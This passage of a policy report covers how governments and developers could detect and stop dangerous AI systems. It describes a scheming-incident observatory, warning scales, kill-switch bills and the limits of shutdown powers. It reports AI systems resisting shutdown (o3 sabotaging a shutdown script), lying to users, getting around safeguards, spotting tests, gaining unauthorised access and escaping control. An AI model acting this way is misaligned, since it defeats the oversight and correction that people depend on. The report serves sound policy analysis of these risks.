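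### Watching what deployed systems do

Governments can also look for threats without the companies' help. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the London think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which searched the social network X for posts that included a screenshot of an AI conversation or a link to one. It screened the posts, scored each on a nine-point scale, kept those scoring five or more and merged reports of the same event.

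The team identified 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one for every 263 transcripts. The monthly count rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7. In some incidents, AI systems ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users. Some caused damage, such as lost files, but none was catastrophic.

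The comparison with general discussion makes it less likely that the rise came only from people talking more about scheming. But it could still have come from many more people using AI agents and so having more mishaps to post. Screenshots can also be faked, unlike shared links to a conversation. The biggest gap is that the method covers only what users noticed and chose to publish, so it would miss a system that hid its actions well or a model still inside a company. But the Observatory covers models from every developer and could, in principle, pick up a widespread problem within minutes.

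### Sorting the signs by severity

All these channels produce observations, and someone has to decide how alarming they are. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of the system's operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown
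- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as passwords or computing power
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drift, a gradual loss of the intended behaviour

Experiments illustrate some of these. When the research group Palisade tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. In an example of goal misgeneralisation, a game-playing agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

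The indicators feed into six warning levels.

| Level | What observers have seen |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indicators in research or in use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
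| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, which developed the scale, placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. Yet it also matched the fake-identities case to three indicators, which on a literal reading of the scale meets one of the criteria for Level 3 and part of the description of Level 4. Level 2 may still have been the sensible rating overall. The scale is a good way to follow a trend, but its current wording is too loose to trigger emergency powers. If Level 3 activated them, lawyers could argue for days about whether the country had reached it.

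### Following one employee's warning

In the 2024 paper's loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system as a research assistant and its research goes two to three times faster. The next system raises the speedup to about ten times. This premise is less hypothetical now than it was in 2024, because AI companies use AI to automate parts of their own research, as Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes. If an engineer at the company in the scenario became worried, her warning could stall at several points.

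1. **At two to three times the old speed, nobody thinks of it as a warning.** The company is delighted, no test has failed and no law requires a report. Only an interviewer who asked about research speed would hear of it.
2. **At ten times, the company's leaders overrule her.** The safety team asks for a slowdown so that it can check security measures that the AI itself designed. Management refuses because a less careful competitor might catch up.
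3. **She doesn't know whom to call.** The company has broken no law, so she may also doubt that whistleblower rules protect her.
4. **The hotline has no category for her report.** She has no victim, no attack and no stolen data to describe, only very fast research.
5. **A senior official asks for proof.** The company's tests suggest the system can nearly deceive its overseers, but it also recognises when someone is testing it, and in ordinary work it mostly behaves like a helpful assistant. An official could reasonably read this evidence either way.
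6. **No rule says what happens next.** Without a trigger, the official calls a meeting to discuss whether to call a larger one.

Delay matters more as the research accelerates. At ten times the old speed, the company does ten months' worth of research between two monthly interviews and five months' worth within California's 15-day reporting period. The best time to catch the problem is therefore at the first step, when the evidence is weakest. Requiring companies to report when AI doubles their research speed would help at that step, but they would have to agree on how to measure it, and the scenario's figure of ten is only a preliminary estimate.

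### How sensitive should a trigger be?

Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. AI companies' safety frameworks also handle escalation differently, so the same finding might reach the chief executive at one company and stay with a team leader at another. Without agreed thresholds, officials have to set their own under pressure.

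A low threshold produces false alarms. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, one of which is a real emergency. A trigger that catches the real one and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 50 false alarms for each true one. That is acceptable if an expert responds to each alarm by phoning the company. But if each alarm shuts down a data centre, the government would soon abandon the policy.

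A high threshold, by contrast, produces warnings too late. The state laws mostly require reports only after injuries or damage, by which time the government would probably hear the news anyway. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own scale, since by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be widely used and may act faster than people can respond.

Governments should set several thresholds for acting on evidence, with higher thresholds for more disruptive actions. Weak evidence should be enough for a phone call or a request for records, but only strong evidence should justify halting a company's work. Arnold and Llerena apply the same logic to reporting, and would define incidents broadly if the report is short and narrowly if it is burdensome.

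Thresholds can lead companies to act. In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and the company paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place, according to Fortune (2026). This is encouraging, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, measured the model against it and decided when the new controls were good enough.

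### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, companies gave the government a serious warning that no known law required them to give. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic secret. They told the US government first and announced the findings publicly on December 5. According to the joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026), the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

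VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. Officials therefore knew months before the public did. The warning was also unusually easy to escalate, because the NSA employs some of the world's best code-breakers, who could see at once why it mattered. There is no equivalent agency for an engineer to contact with concerns about the pace of AI research.

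The public part of the warning went less well. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The same day, it joined two other offices in saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The two messages were compatible, since networks that hold military secrets have to be upgraded earlier than ordinary websites. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. One US official also told people that they didn't have to hoard food.

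The episode is good evidence that companies will volunteer some serious warnings, but weaker evidence that they will volunteer warnings that hurt them. A mathematical discovery is impressive and doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. More than one company had also made similar progress, so none could expect to keep it quiet for long. A company that reported losing control of its own model would be admitting a failure and could face lawsuits and a shutdown. The episode also didn't require anyone to act within hours. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

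According to VandeHei, the Trump administration responded by asking the companies to pause this line of work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

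## Stopping a dangerous system: legal powers and practical means

Wasil and colleagues say the government should halt work on the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring AI experts together with national security experts within 48 hours of learning that a company's AI research is running out of control. Securing the weights is most urgent, because officials can lift or reimpose a halt later but can't undo the spread of a copied model.

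All three are fairly easy if the company cooperates. If it refuses, officials need a legal power to compel it and someone who can physically carry out the order. Legislators in Britain and the United States argued about the legal power for much of late 2026 but gave much less attention to carrying out the order.

Wasil and colleagues describe their account of what happens after the first two days as speculation. They expect the president to take over, and think the US would probably nationalise the most dangerous AI development and look for a deal with China. If both countries could verify compliance, they might agree to limit some kinds of AI system or even run a joint project. Otherwise the US might build such systems itself while restricting China's access to chips and research, and the race could leave scientists too little time to make them safe.

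### When someone else has a copy

In the stolen-weights scenario, a responsible developer has built a system it doesn't know how to control, and it plans to stop for at least a few months while it works on safeguards. Only a moderate number of staff can access the weights, and outsiders occasionally test the company's security. A foreign state steals the weights anyway and uses the system to build stronger systems.

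The developer's pause is now much less useful, because the thief has no reason to observe it. The foreign state could lose control of the system, or keep control and use it to attack other countries. The US government can't order a foreign state to delete the weights, and a state that agreed to do so might keep a copy. The remaining option is diplomacy with everyone who has the weights, which is why Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on the period before the theft. If intelligence agencies see signs of a planned theft, the government could lock down the data centre, warn the suspected attacker or disrupt its hacking operations. For the most powerful models, Wasil and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on computers with no outside connection and giving access only to people with security clearances.

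The released-weights scenario involves no crime. A company's tests show that its model could help people make biological weapons, so engineers add safeguards. Some of the company's scientists doubt that the safeguards will hold. Others argue that publishing the model will help defenders more than attackers, and the executives agree. Within months of the release, users find a cheap way around the safeguards.

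Withdrawing a model after its weights have been published would achieve little, so officials would have to rely on other defences, such as disease surveillance and vaccines. The government could instead act before publication, by banning the release of certain weights or requiring the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. Wasil and colleagues would apply such rules only to the few models that pose a credible threat to national security. That limits the burden on open research, but someone still has to identify those models before release, when the evidence is most disputed.

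### What developers can do themselves

A developer has many more options while the model runs only on computers it controls. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sets out a response framework for developers with four stages:

1. **Prepare**: decide who may restrict the model, and tell customers that this could happen.
2. **Monitor**: watch how people use the model and investigate signs of danger.
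3. **Execute**: choose a restriction that fits the problem, from blocking one user or removing one ability to shutting the model down.
4. **Recover**: fix the fault, restore the service carefully and learn from the incident.

The range of restrictions is the most useful part. If a company's only option is a complete shutdown, it will hesitate, because thousands of customers may depend on the model. If it also has narrower options, it can block a single account within minutes and apologise if it was wrong.

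Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face breach and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would be fast, but a false alarm could cut off customers before anyone has checked it. Axios also points out that advanced systems run across many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop them. Companies are therefore combining defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they use.

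### Britain debates a kill switch

Britain would have particular difficulty stopping a dangerous system because foreign companies build most of the leading models. It also had no AI-specific law at the start of 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. Ministers had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models but had not published a bill.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind the Loss of Control Observatory, proposed emergency powers for that expected bill. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, an article by Nathan Gevao for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the proposal. Ministers could make AI companies hand over information, direct what the companies do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would join regular tests of the country's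 readiness. The think tank argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and relied on voluntary commitments that were "imperfect and fragile". TIME suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction could copy the approach.

The three powers differ in how difficult they are to use. A company can answer a demand for information within hours and lose little if the alarm turns out to be false. Officials can direct a company only if they know what to tell it to do. Restricting access to a model can hurt every hospital or business that uses it.

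#### The shutdown amendments

The expected AI bill didn't arrive, so supporters of emergency powers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services from cyberattack. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the bill had reached its report stage in the House of Commons by May 2026.

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres too if they threatened national security (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). He called the power a "vital safety net". The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar measure in the Commons. The advocacy group ControlAI, which also wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI, backs both proposals (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful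 AI systems*).

*Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". If the clause passed, ministers would still have to write the regulations before they could use these powers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

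The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the same models elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access would do little to protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the US.

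This is a good argument against relying on a kill switch, but a weaker one against having it. Blocking British users from a model in California won't stop the model. But both amendments also cover data centres, so Britain could order the shutdown of a harmful system running in a British one. Officials might also want to disconnect a foreign model from the power grid or the health service if they discovered a hidden backdoor. A kill switch would be useful in fewer emergencies than its supporters suggest, but those emergencies are plausible.

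#### What the government chose instead

On October 12 the government announced its own measures. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government also promised to look at how companies could report near misses and to explore using the cyber bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office accepted that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

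A week later the government tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it would help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Elle Smith (2026) reads it as much broader in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In her account, officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. The law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model.

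The government appears to have accepted much of the think tank's case for powers to compel information and some of its case for powers to direct companies, but rejected a general power to shut systems down. That is a reasonable place to start, because officials can't use a shutdown power well if they don't know which systems are running where. But it leaves them with little they can do if the information they obtain reveals a serious danger.

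On October 24, Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected Monday, October 26 to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. She also worried that companies would keep their best models out of Britain. Research she cites found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those delays came before the clause and so can't measure its effect, though they show that foreign companies can respond to regulation by staying away. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow, so Parliament's approval wouldn't settle the details.

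### Proposals in the United States

The US has jurisdiction over several of the leading developers, so a US shutdown order could reach the original model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with bipartisan support in 2026, relies on the companies to act. According to the German broadcaster DW, a company whose system went rogue would disable or throttle the technical processes that keep it running, rather than flip a physical switch.

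The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the bill would itself create danger. One plausible danger is that attackers could target a built-in switch. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, anyone who steals control of its switch can disrupt them all at once. This is a reason to protect the switch, for instance by requiring two people in different places to approve its use, though each extra approval would slow a shutdown.

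Members of Congress have also put forward three broader proposals, according to the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would step in:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
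- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Neither these proposals nor Lieu's bill is law. Requiring approval before release would help most in the released-weights scenario, where an order issued after release comes too late. It would help less if a model escaped during internal testing, before the company had applied to release it. Government evaluators inside the company might notice the escape, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

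The administration may already be able to stop AI systems through informal pressure. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, claims that the US government forced Anthropic to turn off its newest models, cutting off British users without warning. This is a single secondhand account and needs confirmation, although VandeHei also reports that the administration has pulled back several models. Informal pressure is fast, but there are no published criteria for using it, and the company has no obvious way to challenge it. A law could therefore limit the government's power over AI companies as well as add to it.

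### Who could pull the plug?

If officials decided to stop an AI system and the company couldn't or wouldn't do it, they might try to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and lawfully.

In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting money from them. The table applies the paper's six steps to this case.

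| Step | Who could act | On what authority | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Notice the problem | The firm or the developer | Their own oversight of the system | Nobody may be watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the agent and cancel its accounts | The developer or cloud provider | Voluntary action | Nobody has a complete list of the accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Its control over its own model | The licence gives it no control over the firm's version |
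| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | Voluntary action or a court order | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | Existing laws, which are ill-suited, untested or both | Officials must reach many private companies, and one missed connection is a problem |
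| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | No lawful route that is fast enough | Backup power keeps the facility running |

The third step is the most surprising, because the company that built the model cannot switch it off. It has licensed the model to another business and does not control the computers running it. A contract could easily fix this if developers insisted on a right to suspend any adapted version in an emergency and kept the technical means to do so.

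If nobody acts voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think going to court is the realistic option. Government lawyers could draft the application in advance and find out which judge would hear it at night. Operators also need a reason to cooperate. The House of Lords Library describes a proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, to make cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems on their hardware, which would encourage them to find such systems and build their own off switches.

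Cutting grid power is a poor substitute for any of this. Data centres have on-site backup power because their customers pay them to survive blackouts, and in two recent events it kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Someone would also have to stop the backup supply, which probably means getting the operator's help or sending people into the building. An operator willing to help could have shut down the right machines at step 4. A power cut would also interrupt service for the other customers in a shared data centre.

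Officials would also need to know where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. If the system can move to new computers faster than officials can issue orders, cutting the power at one site is unlikely to work. Colgan and colleagues therefore argue for a power cut only when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. In a much worse emergency, they expect governments might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, but backup generators would still keep the hardware running.

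### The harm a shutdown does

A shutdown can itself be a disaster. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that authorities who don't know which services depend on a system may have to choose between leaving it running and disabling infrastructure far beyond the original incident. Internet-wide measures would be worse. Michael Vermeer, who studied ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world, found that such measures could slow it but would severely disrupt essential services, and probably wouldn't work completely because the internet has so many alternative routes. He also considered using specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system, but regards this as speculative and notes that people could lose control of those programs too.

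A simple calculation shows what officials have to weigh. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *s* the chance that a shutdown works, *D* the damage it would prevent and *C* the cost of the shutdown itself. Shutting down is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *s* × *D* > *C*

Suppose the shutdown would cost $10 million and, if the alarm is real, would certainly prevent $1 billion of damage. Officials should act if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If copies of the system elsewhere cut the shutdown's chance of working to 50%, the threshold rises to 2%. If a hospital network also depends on the data centre, and this raises the cost to $100 million, the threshold rises to 20%.

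The figures are invented, and nobody will have good ones in a real emergency, but the calculation shows why preparation matters so much. Hospitals that have a fallback reduce *C*, and a tested procedure raises *s*, so officials can act on weaker evidence. Waiting gives investigators time to find out whether the alarm is real, but the system may do more damage or spread further in the meantime. A shutdown would then prevent less harm and be less likely to work. Officials can often avoid this choice by first taking a minor, reversible step, such as disconnecting one system for an hour while they investigate.

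The calculation leaves out the risk that a government will misuse the power. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an alarm was exaggerated, because much of the evidence would be secret. Requiring a judge's approval before every order would make abuse harder, but it would bring back the delay that emergency powers are supposed to remove.

A better compromise is to let a named official order an immediate shutdown when conditions set in law are met, and have the order expire after perhaps 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The judge could see the secret evidence, and the government could publish its reasons once the danger had passed. The law should also provide compensation for companies when an order turns out to be mistaken. Compensation would make officials more careful about using the power and give data centre operators less reason to consult a lawyer before complying.
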